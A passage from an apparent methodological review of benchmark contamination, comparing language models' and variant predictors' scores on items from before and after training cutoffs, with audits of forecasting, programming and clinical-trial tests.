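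Only 12 of the 60 predictors in the assessment were submitted to the challenge. Scores for another 40 came from a database released in April 2021, so they were also fixed in advance. Others, including AlphaMissense, came out after the deadline, so Rastogi and colleagues had to establish that their training had not used later clinical labels.

The best predictors, ClinPred and MetaRNN, had an AUC of 0.92, while AlphaMissense had 0.88. A baseline that scored each variant only by the share of earlier labelled variants in its gene that were pathogenic reached 0.74. Sealing predictions therefore doesn't remove the advantage of related items. When Rastogi and colleagues balanced the labels within each gene, many predictors trained on clinical labels scored lower, but those trained without them did not. Part of the lost advantage was legitimate, because some genes do tolerate mutations better than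 others.

The sealed deadline does not prevent circular labels, which are labels assigned with help from the predictor being tested. Under guidelines from 2015, laboratories could count a predictor's score as supporting evidence when classifying a variant, and recent recommendations let some predictors count for more. A laboratory may therefore have used a predictor to assign a label that CAGI then used to test the same predictor. Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor* that existing predictors may influence labels in ClinVar, the main public database.

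Using a predictor's answers to label variants could change a ranking. Suppose predictors A and B each classify 80% of variants correctly and make their errors independently. Laboratories have enough other evidence to find the true label for 80% of variants, and they adopt A's answer for the other 20%. A would then score higher than B on average, although the two are equally accurate.

| Predictor | Agreement on the 80% with true labels | Agreement on the 20% labelled by A | Measured accuracy |
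|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% | 84% |
| B | 80% | 68% | 77.6% |

B agrees with A when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree in 68% of cases. The measured difference between them is 6.4 points, although they are equally good. Real laboratories combine several kinds of evidence, so the effect is probably smaller than if they copied one predictor's answers. But newer labels are more susceptible to this effect because laboratories have been giving predictors more weight, so using a later test set could make the problem worse.

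Labels and predictors can also share evidence. Laboratories often call a variant benign because it is common in the population, and some predictors use how common it is as an input. Rastogi and colleagues removed variants with a frequency above 5%, but the remaining benign variants were more common than the pathogenic ones. ClinPred and MetaRNN did markedly worse when the benign variants were very rare, though they still beat most other predictors.

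Nobody knows by how much circularity raised the CAGI scores. Every predictor did better on pathogenic variants from ClinVar, where laboratories apply the guidelines, than on those from HGMD, a database compiled from research papers. Circularity could contribute to this difference, but so could incorrect labels in HGMD. Rastogi and colleagues want databases to record the evidence behind each classification, so that assessors could leave out labels that had relied on a predictor.

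### Laboratory assays as independent labels

Laboratory assays can provide labels without using a predictor. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each works, for example by the growth rate of yeast cells that depend on it. Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification*, compared 97 predictors with such measurements for 207,460 variants of 36 human proteins. They removed variants found in ClinVar or in gnomAD, a large population database. They also ranked variants only within each protein, so information about which genes tend to cause disease could not improve a predictor's results.

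They then compared the results with the performance of 83 of the predictors on clinical data from 819 proteins. For each benchmark, they calculated how often a predictor beat each of the others. Among predictors that had used no human clinical or population data, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.978. For those trained on clinical labels, the correlation was 0.839, and many did relatively better on the clinical data. SNPred and MetaRNN ranked first and second on the clinical data, but 13th and 18th on the assays.

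Livesey and Marsh attribute most of this shift to circularity. But their clinical benchmark included variants that some predictors had trained on, so ordinary leakage could account for much of the shift, and the result doesn't show how far predictors had influenced the labels. The close agreement for the other predictors is more informative, because it suggests that assays and clinical data rank methods in much the same order when neither kind of leakage is likely.

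Assays also have limits. A variant may cause disease through a function the assay doesn't measure, and the best predictor's correlation with the assay averaged only 0.58 across the 36 proteins. Where a protein had several sets of measurements, Livesey and Marsh chose the set that agreed best with the predictors as a group. This can't have favoured one predictor much, but it probably made overall agreement look better. Five predictors had been trained on assay data, so the comparison left out the proteins used in that training.

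Unreleased assay results avoid that last difficulty. CAGI has used them for challenges on individual proteins, including UBE2I, PTEN and HMBS. As with the Mac1 structures, the answers already existed but were not public, so these tests depend on the laboratory keeping its results private until predictions are submitted.

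## Language models scored on items from before and after their cutoff

A sealed challenge works only if teams submit their predictions in advance. Evaluators usually get access to a commercial language model after it is finished, and most of the questions they can ask it are already public. They therefore compare its scores on items from before and after its cutoff. This practice developed around programming contests, which publish new problems with exact dates and tests that a computer can run.

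### Programming contests and the first comparisons

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) cites an informal test that Horace He posted in March 2023. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison on nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems, using a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021.

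| Difficulty | Solved, problems up to September 2021 | Solved, later problems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81% | 12% |
| Medium | 44% | 0% |
| Hard | 11% | 0% |

With five attempts instead of one, GPT-4's success rate on medium-difficulty problems rose from 43% to 69% for the older problems, but only from 0% to 3% for the newer ones.

Huang and colleagues took the drop as a sign of possible contamination and of weak reasoning on unfamiliar problems. A drop this large in the month of the cutoff suggests contamination, but the scores alone can't rule out that the contests changed at about the same time. Codeforces rates a problem's difficulty by how human contestants did on it, so grouping the problems by rating controls for what is hard for people, which may not be what is hard for GPT-4.

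If GPT-4 had memorised solutions, it should do better on problems that appear more often on the web, but only on those from before its cutoff. Roberts and colleagues tested for this pattern because a change in the contests would not produce it. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code repositories on GitHub. They then estimated how the share of tests that GPT-4's programs passed depended on the logarithm of this count, allowing for the problem's difficulty.

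The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of passing a test divided by the chance of failing it. A ratio of 1.045 means the odds rise by 4.5% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm, and a ratio of 1 means no relationship.

| | Before the cutoff (6,738 problems) | After the cutoff (1,378 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (95% interval 1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
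| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

GPT-4's advantage on problems that programmers often copy disappears after the cutoff. These problems may be simpler or closer to textbook exercises, which would help a model even without leakage, but that advantage should continue after the cutoff. Harder contests would lower the scores on later problems without removing the advantage on frequently copied ones. The contrast is less clear for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the interval for the later problems includes the estimate for the earlier ones.

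The relationship is weak, however. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with a thousand mentions has odds about 35% higher than a problem with one, which would raise a 50% pass rate to 58%. That difference is far smaller than the drops Huang and colleagues measured. The count is a crude measure of exposure, since GPT-4 could also have seen a problem on Codeforces or elsewhere. The intervals are probably too narrow because the regression counts each test as a separate trial, although a program tends to pass or fail many of a problem's tests together. Roberts and colleagues also acknowledge that an unknown factor could have influenced both exposure and performance.

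The relationship was stronger on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles with numerical answers. The odds ratio for GPT-4 was 1.48 before the cutoff. There was no post-cutoff odds ratio to compare it with, because neither model solved any of the 70 or so newer puzzles.

### One model, one platform, one date

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared different models and different contest sites over the same months. It collected 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all from LeetCode and AtCoder. Its measure, pass@1, is the share of attempts that produce a program passing every test.

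A 33-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 and close to 0% on those from September, when DeepSeek released its models. The monthly figures are rough because the benchmark has only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, but the standard error at 60% accuracy is about 12 points, so chance can't plausibly explain a 60-point drop.

The DeepSeek model's scores on AtCoder problems were fairly stable over the same period, except perhaps in May and June. They should have fallen too if the model were simply worse at newer programming problems. Several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 3, showed no sharp change from month to month. If LeetCode had made its contests much harder in September, these models should also have done worse. Training on old LeetCode problems explains both results. DeepSeek's developers had acknowledged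 this possibility after their models scored higher on the July and August contests.

GPT-4o's scores on LeetCode also dropped, but starting in November 2023, which matched its own cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, fell from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. This much smaller drop would be weak evidence of leakage by itself.

In *LeetCodeDataset*, Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 256 LeetCode problems published after July 2024. The monthly scores of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Max rose and fell together, which they attributed mainly to changes in problem difficulty. Someone who had plotted only one of those models could have mistaken a hard month for the effect of a cutoff.

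### Questions rewritten by a language model

A drop in scores after the cutoff also depends on how evaluators word the questions. *Test of Time*, by Zhang and colleagues, includes both the fill-in-the-blank test on mathematics abstracts described in the theory section and a much larger test of model-written questions. The larger test drew on 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into 1,643 questions, each with a single answer and a solution of more than five steps.

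Eight models from four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025, answered the questions. On average, they scored 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8). In physics, all eight scored higher on the later questions, by between 0.4 and 5.9 points. The interval is probably too narrow, because Zhang and colleagues treated the 16 results (eight models in two subjects) as independent, although the models answered the same questions. The results still rule out a general decline like the ones on Codeforces.

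On fill-in-the-blank questions from 400 of these papers, three models' scores declined by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points, less than the 3.5 to 5.3 points on the earlier set of papers. With five blanks per paper, the standard error of each difference is at least 2 points, so no single decline is convincing on its own.

Other material also showed that wording matters. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same program still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had declined on the original problems but no longer did so clearly on the reworded ones. On multiple-choice questions about events listed in Wikipedia, rewording changed the difference across the cutoff as follows:

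| Model | Change in accuracy after the cutoff, original wording | Same, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 points | −0.6 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 points | +2.8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.6 points | −5.0 points |

GPT-4o mini still declined by 5 points, so rewording does not always remove the pattern. One would expect this for questions about events, because knowing what happened helps however the question is phrased.

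To find out why rewording matters, Zhang and colleagues used the open model OLMo-2. They chose 40 papers that were certainly in its training data and estimated which of 10,000 sampled training documents had most influenced its answers. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked as the most influential document 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For the model-written questions, it ranked first 17.5% of the time and in the top three 25% of the time. OLMo-2 apparently drew on the source papers much less when answering the model-written questions, even though it had been trained on them.

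A flat profile is therefore inconclusive, as the theory section explained, and so is a rise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that newer papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the questions easier. If the newer questions were 5 points easier and leakage added 3 points to scores on the older ones, scores would rise by 2 points across the cutoff, and there would appear to be no leakage.

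Evaluators can learn more by scoring models on the original and reworded versions of questions from before and after the cutoff. A rewording that only blocks recall should lower scores on older questions but not on newer ones. If both fall equally, the rewording has probably just made the questions harder.

### Gaps in models that could not have seen the answers

Forecasting questions are harder to interpret, because the recency effect matters more for current affairs than for algorithms. In a 2026 audit, Zhang and Stadie tested recent models on 1,646 yes/no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. They measured how much each model improved on the crowd's Brier score, with web search unavailable and extended reasoning switched off where possible.

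This audit is the source of the gaps of 0.044 to 0.061 reported earlier for four of five models without leakage. Every question resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie split each model's questions at their median date. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017. It had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only March to July 2026, while GPT-5's covered more than a year and a half.

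Zhang and Stadie then scored all five models on that same short period. The gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. So the original gaps depended more on the length of the period than on the model. The check also makes it unlikely that one developer had seriously misstated its cutoff, because its model's gap should then have stood out. But GPT-5.5's interval runs from −0.034 to 0.049, so the check is not precise enough to rule out a fairly large gap. It also doesn't show whether the models' knowledge had gone out of date or the questions had changed.

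The next step was to look for leakage on questions that some models could have seen. Zhang and Stadie compared questions resolved before and after July 2025 and used GPT-5 as the clean model, since its cutoff was in September 2024. They chose it before looking at the results because its scores on later questions resembled those of their main target, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The right-hand column subtracts GPT-5's own gap:

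| Model | Before-and-after gap (95% interval) | Gap after subtracting GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 (−0.008 to 0.108) | 0.020 (−0.063 to 0.074) |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 (0.008 to 0.074) | 0.000 (−0.039 to 0.026) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 (−0.008 to 0.055) | −0.016 (−0.058 to 0.010) |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 (−0.025 to 0.042) | −0.031 (−0.076 to −0.002) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 (−0.021 to 0.027) | −0.034 (−0.088 to 0.000) |

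None of the adjusted gaps is significantly positive, but only MiniMax-M3's gap was significant before the adjustment, so the initial evidence of leakage was weaker than five positive gaps might suggest. The adjustment also lowers every gap by about 0.04, because GPT-5's own gap was about that size. If GPT-5's gap was unusually large for reasons specific to that model, all five adjusted gaps are too low. The two significantly negative gaps suggest this, since leakage is unlikely to make a model look worse on the older questions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the clean model instead, the five adjusted gaps ranged from −0.004 to 0.050, and none was significant.

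A badly matched control can widen the gap. With the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, Qwen3.5's adjusted gap rose from 0.020 to 0.055, though this was not significant either. Qwen3.5's developers give only a year, 2026, for its cutoff, so it may have seen outcomes from both before and after July 2025. If this inflated its scores equally in both periods, the comparison would not detect it.

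Zhang and Stadie also looked for a jump at the cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. None of the four jumps was significant. The smallest effect the test could reliably detect ranged from 0.053 to 0.111, depending on the model. The twin model that trained on 64 documents about each outcome gained only 0.063, so the test could have missed substantial leakage.

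### Archived forecasts and GPT-5.5

ForecastBench also records models' answers to questions that are still open, so these forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes. They can come from a recent model related to the tested one, so the control does not need an early cutoff.

Suppose GPT-5 Mini forecast in September 2025 whether a bill would pass by mid-November, and an evaluator asks GPT-5.5 the same question in 2026. GPT-5.5's cutoff is 1 December 2025, so its training data may include the outcome. If the bill's deadline were in January 2026, the outcome could not be in either model's training data. If outcomes leaked, GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5 Mini's archived forecasts should be larger on questions resolved just before December than on those resolved just after.

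Zhang and Stadie made this comparison with archived forecasts from GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, and repeated it with other choices:

| Comparison | Jump (95% interval) | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, within 90 days of the cutoff | 0.078 (0.057 to 0.124) | 60 and 339 |
| Within 60 days | 0.087 (0.067 to 0.218) | 47 and 284 |
| Within 120 days | 0.061 (0.024 to 0.093) | 65 and 434 |
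| Only archived forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead | 0.108 (0.057 to 0.192) | 31 and 300 |
| Only GPT-5 Mini's archived forecasts | 0.086 (0.063 to 0.136) | 60 and 339 |
| False cutoff, 1 March 2026 | 0.007 (−0.020 to 0.041) | 339 and 400 |
| False cutoff, 1 April 2026 | 0.030 (0.004 to 0.065) | 285 and 404 |

A jump of 0.078 is large, given that answering 50% to everything gives a penalty of only 0.25. The jump appears with every window tested. A slow change in GPT-5.5's lead can't explain it, since adjusting for the trend after the cutoff lowers the estimate only to 0.074.

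The false cutoffs are a reason for caution, because the analysis found a significant jump in April 2026, where there should be none. The method thus produces false jumps more often than its intervals imply. Still, the largest jump at any date without a cutoff that Zhang and Stadie tried, including in a check with another model, was 0.048 in size, which is below the lower end of the main interval, 0.057. The whole analysis also depends on 60 questions from before the cutoff.

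The archived and new forecasts also came from different procedures. When Zhang and Stadie put old questions to GPT-5 again, its probabilities were on average 0.029 higher than in its archived forecasts, and DeepSeek-V3.1's were 0.021 higher. Although a constant difference in score would cancel out when calculating a jump, a constant difference in probability might not, because its effect on the Brier score depends on the share of events that happen, as with the twin model's bias towards "no". Comparing DeepSeek-V3.1 with its own archived forecasts gave a jump of 0.031 at the same date, but the interval, from −0.019 to 0.328, is too wide to be conclusive.

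Relative to MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5's jump was only 0.034 and not significant. This is weaker evidence against leakage than it seems, because both controls have cutoffs in January 2026 and may have been trained on the same older outcomes, so subtracting their scores could remove real leakage. For GPT-5.4, the archived forecasts gave 0.037, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.158.

GPT-5.5 probably benefited from outcomes in its training data, but the size of the benefit is unclear because the jump in the twin experiment was about twice the true inflation. Zhang and Stadie therefore call their result a sign of contamination at the cutoff and do not subtract it from GPT-5.5's overall score.

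*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) shows how much leakage could affect comparisons between models. On a set of 208 forecasting questions, many of which resolved before some models' cutoffs, cloud-hosted models led locally run ones by 35.8%. On 94 questions chosen to be free of leakage, the lead was 8.9%. The models' rankings on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.53. Two Gemini models also gave more extreme probabilities for events before their cutoffs, as expected if they had partly memorized the outcomes. But the analysis doesn't control for legitimate recent knowledge, which can also make a model more confident. A ranking based on 94 questions would also change somewhat by chance.

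### The audit on programming problems

Zhang and Stadie applied the same kind of test to LiveCodeBench, which had grown to 1,055 problems by April 2025. The controls were models with cutoffs later than the problems. These models may have seen every solution, but their exposure did not change in, for example, October 2023, so a change in their scores at that date should reflect the problems' difficulty.

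GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 9.0 percentage points more than the controls' at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant change at any of the other five dates tested. Adjusted for difficulty, the estimates were 8.9 points (95% interval 1.5 to 16.6) for GPT-4o and 7.9 (−0.2 to 15.6) for Claude, so the evidence for Claude is weaker. GPT-4o's result agrees with the drop that Jain and colleagues saw, but it comes from many of the same test problems, so it is not a separate confirmation.

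For models with later cutoffs, Zhang and Stadie generated new solutions and found no clear leakage:

| Model | Cutoff | Jump in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 (−5.8 to 7.2) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | 5.1 (−1.3 to 11.5) |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 (−18.5 to −5.1) |
| Kimi K2-0905 | December 2024 | −0.2 (−7.8 to 7.5) |

DeepSeek-V3-0324's scores jumped significantly on contests from April and May 2024, before its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie suggest that solutions to those contests may have been especially common in its training data, but they don't claim to have detected leakage.

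GPT-5's result is the biggest problem for the method. The controls improved relative to GPT-5 after September 2024, for reasons unrelated to leakage into GPT-5. If a mismatch with the controls can produce a false jump of −12 points, it could presumably also produce one of +9. The null results at other dates make this explanation less likely for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but don't rule it out.

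### Benchmarks that add new problems

Such tests work on newer models only if new problems keep being added. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review from October 2026, notes that LiveCodeBench's latest set ends in April 2025, which leaves no clean split for models with later cutoffs. LiveCodeBench Pro's last set covers July to September 2025. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, which test models on real software repositories, still add tasks.

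*InteractBench* (2026) includes a check on six models, among them Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each year, it plots a model's average score on all the competitive programming problems from that year onwards. The scores change gradually, without a cliff. However, this kind of plot can smooth a cliff away. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from each year up to 2024 but only 30% of those from 2025, with equal numbers per year:

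| Problems included | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2021 onwards | 54% |
| 2022 onwards | 52.5% |
| 2023 onwards | 50% |
| 2024 onwards | 45% |
| 2025 only | 30% |

The score halves in a single year, but the curve slopes down from the start. Plotting each year separately would show the fall much more clearly.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place, and marks the results of any model released after the contest. Many models scored 10–20% higher on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) than on the 2025 one, which *MathArena* describes as a strong sign of contamination. However, the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the 2024 exam may have been easier. Finding the same gap in many models doesn't rule this out, because they all answered the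 same 60 problems.

New contests can also contain old material. Balunovic and colleagues found eight of the 2025 AIME problems, more than a quarter of the total, online in similar form. The gap between scores on the two years' contests could therefore understate how much leakage inflated the older score, as with new proteins that have old relatives.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the platform has since added the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 Harvard-MIT tournament. These give later models newer problems, but leakage is hard to detect by comparing scores that are already high. GPT-5 solved 95% of the 2025 AIME. If a model could solve 95% without leakage, memorising every answer would add only 5 percentage points, or one or two problems.

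*Beyond Passing Tests* gives a top score of 97% in September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a fixed set of 500 software tasks. OpenAI had stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February, calling it "increasingly contaminated". Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix, or details of the problem word for word, for some of the tasks, which is evidence of contamination that does not depend on dates.

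## Audits of the dates, inputs and labels behind temporal tests

Most temporal tests rely on dates and inputs that somebody else recorded for another purpose. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Camilla Fezzi checked such records for a set of cancer trials and found that a test that had seemed to rule out memorisation could not detect it.

Fezzi asked four language models to forecast whether Phase 3 trials, the large late-stage tests of a treatment, would finish or stop early. The data came from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US registry. Of 675 trials that began after 2015, 509 (75%) had completed and 166 had stopped early. Each prompt described the trial's design, including treatments, enrolment and eligibility rules, but left out its title and registry number. Claude Opus 5.5 had an AUC of 0.923, GPT-5.5 0.874, Gemini 3.6 Flash 0.868 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 0.767. A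 conventional gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, scored 0.716 after training on trials that began by 2015.

### Grouping trials by when their results appeared

To test whether memorization explains such scores, an evaluator might group the trials by the year the registry posted their results and check whether scores drop in the newest group. The tree serves as a control for difficulty because its training data included no outcomes from the test trials.

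| Forecaster | Results posted by 2022 (295 trials) | 2023–24 (243) | 2025 or later (137) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted tree | 0.789 | 0.735 | 0.550 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.949 | 0.908 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.920 | 0.842 | 0.816 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.892 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.781 |

Based on these figures, the language models' scores don't seem to be inflated by leakage. The tree's score fell the most, which suggests that the newest trials are harder and that the language models handle them better.

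But all 675 trials, including those in the newest group, had reached primary completion before Claude's training cutoff, and all but one had done so before GPT-5.5's. Results typically appear a year after a trial ends, though its outcome can become known sooner. Memory could therefore have helped the models equally in all three groups.

### An enrolment figure that gives away the outcome

The tree's decline had another cause. Once a trial ends, the registry shows how many patients actually enrolled instead of how many the organisers had planned for. If a trial planned for 600 patients stops after 280, its record shows 280, a number that nobody could have known when the trial began. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version of a record, so Fezzi could recover the planned figures and test each number as a forecast by itself:

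| Trials ranked by | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Planned enrolment | 0.455 (0.405 to 0.507) |
| Actual enrolment | 0.659 (0.602 to 0.712) |
| Actual ÷ planned enrolment | 0.755 (0.708 to 0.800) |

Planned enrolment alone did not predict whether a trial would be completed. Actual enrolment divided by planned enrolment predicted it better than the tree did with all its inputs. The median ratio was 1.02 for completed trials and 0.47 for stopped ones. Removing the actual enrolment figure cut the tree's AUC from 0.716 to 0.556, so the leak accounted for about three quarters of the tree's performance above chance. The language models' AUC fell by only 0.024 to 0.051.

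The leak also explains why the tree did so badly on the newest group. In the oldest group, stopped trials had enrolled a median of 63 patients and completed trials 311, so low enrolment was a sign that a trial had stopped. The stopped trials in the newest group had run for longer and enrolled a median of 358 patients, more than the 228.5 for completed trials. Enrolment alone had an AUC of 0.739 in the oldest group and 0.490, about chance, in the newest. The tree's low score on the newest group is therefore weak evidence about whether those trials were harder to predict. An evaluator who subtracted the tree's decline from a language model's decline would have been correcting for a change in the leak.

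Forecasting systems that search the web face the same problem, because a page can keep its original date after its content changes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search restricted to January–September 2024 that returned a page dated 14 January highlighting a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October.

The choice of questions can leak answers too. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 uses only questions that have already resolved, and one of them, written in 2021, is whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died, and a model could use the selection rule to infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another had this flaw. They recommend using only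 questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

### Asking models to identify the trials

Fezzi used a recognition probe to measure memory more directly. The prompt gave a trial's design without its title, registry number or enrolment, and asked whether the model recognised the trial. If so, the model had to give the trial's name, number and outcome.

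| Model | Claimed to recognise the trial | Gave the exact registry number | Remembered outcome was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 69% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 63% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91% | 43% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 46% | 72% |

A model can't work out an eight-digit registry number from a trial's design, so the second column is strong evidence that these trials were in the models' training data. Even in the newest group, the models gave the exact number for 36–66% of trials. The first column is nearly useless because every model reported knowing almost everything.

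The remembered outcomes are weaker evidence than the numbers. Since 75% of the trials completed, always answering "completed" would do about as well as GPT-5.5 and slightly better than DeepSeek. A reported memory may also be a guess. Of the trials that Claude reported remembering as stopped, 30% had completed, as had 53% of DeepSeek's.

When the prompt gave only the registry number and title, Claude's AUC was 0.887, compared with 0.899 for the full design without enrolment, and the other models' scores changed just as little. The eligibility rules and the rest of the design therefore added almost nothing once a model knew which trial it was. The models may have remembered the outcomes, but a title also usually reveals the disease and the drug. With only those two facts, Claude scored 0.870, and some of that could come from legitimate knowledge of how similar drugs had fared.

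A failed probe doesn't show that a trial is unfamiliar either. Claude's AUC was 0.819 on the 178 trials that no model could name, compared with 0.722 on the 136 newer trials described below.

### Trials that ended after the cutoff

Fezzi then collected 136 other cancer trials whose registry status first became final on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cutoff. Fezzi gave the models the last version of each record from before its status became final, without the enrolment figure. The last column covers the 43 of these trials whose status became final after all the stated cutoffs.

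| Forecaster | Original 675 trials, without enrolment | 136 trials from December 2025 | 43 trials from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| Gradient-boosted tree | 0.556 | 0.566 | 0.507 |

On the 136 trials, only Claude and GPT-5.5 were clearly better than chance. The test is strictly post-cutoff only for GPT-5.5, because Claude's cutoff is in June 2026, Gemini's is in March, and DeepSeek's developers don't state one. Some outcomes may have been known before GPT-5.5's cutoff, because the registry can be slow to update and 27 of the trials had reached primary completion before 2024. The models ranked in the same order on a stricter set of 83 trials, none of which had reached primary completion more than six months before the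 cutoff.

GPT-5.5's drop of almost 0.2 can't all be attributed to lost memory, because the newer trials were still running in late 2025 and may be harder to forecast. The tree's score did not fall, but it was already so close to chance on the original trials that it had little room to drop. For forecasts of current trials, 0.65 to 0.72 is still a better guide to the two best models' performance than 0.84 to 0.90.

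### Comparing models with different cutoffs

If remembered outcomes give Claude its advantage over GPT-5.5, its lead should be largest on trials that ended between the two models' cutoffs, since only Claude could have seen how they ended. Fezzi found the opposite:

| Trials | Models that could have seen the outcomes | Claude's lead in AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original 675 | both | 0.055 (0.032 to 0.080) |
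| 93 that became final from December 2025 to June 2026 | Claude only | 0.010 (−0.068 to 0.092) |
| 43 that became final from July 2026 | neither | 0.237 (0.064 to 0.437) |

Claude's lead was 0.227 smaller on the 93 earlier trials than on the 43 later ones (95% interval 0.042 to 0.447). Two comparisons involving Gemini showed a difference in the same direction, but neither was significant. Fezzi concludes that remembered outcomes don't cause the differences between the models, though they may still help each model.

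The evidence for this is weak. Without memorisation, one would expect Claude's lead to be about the same in both periods, not much larger in the second. Only nine of the 43 later trials stopped early, and all three comparisons depend on them. Ranking one of those nine differently can change a model's AUC by up to 0.11. More recent knowledge could also have affected the results. By July 2026, GPT-5.5's knowledge was at least seven months old, while Claude may have known about a sponsor's recent money troubles. That would increase Claude's lead on the later trials and could hide a benefit from memorisation on the earlier ones.

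A similar comparison on forecasting questions did point to leakage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek's stated cutoff but after GPT-5.1's, so only DeepSeek could have been trained on the answers. DeepSeek had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.136 against 0.204. On questions that postdated both cutoffs, it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21).

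The study also used human forecasters to check whether the newer questions were harder. Their early predictions had a Brier score of 0.232 on questions from before all nine tested models' cutoffs and 0.243 on questions from after them, while the models' average worsened from 0.11 to 0.24. Telling the models to use only what they knew before 2023 removed just 48% of their advantage on the older questions. Their written reasoning still rarely mentioned anything later, so reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check for leakage.

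*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) found no such advantage with two versions of Claude Sonnet. The paper compares them on 1,152 questions that it treats as post-cutoff. By the listed cutoffs, version 4.6 could have seen the answers to 480 of these (about 40%) that version 4.5 could not, yet 4.6 did no better overall. However, the paper lists a cutoff of January 2026 for 4.6 and a release date of December 2025, so at least one of these dates is wrong. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) made a related check on models that score company earnings calls and reports that different cutoffs did not explain why the models disagreed.

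### How far stated cutoffs can be wrong

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for sudden drops in answer quality.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Drops in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
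| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Grok-4's estimated knowledge cutoff matches its stated one. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have had only partial knowledge of the almost two years before its stated cutoff, and GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge drops off ten months before its own. Asking a model for its cutoff is no substitute for estimating it. When asked, Grok-4 gave November 2023 and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. The estimates can also mislead, because developers train some models to decline questions about recent events, which can make a model appear to lack information that was in its training data.

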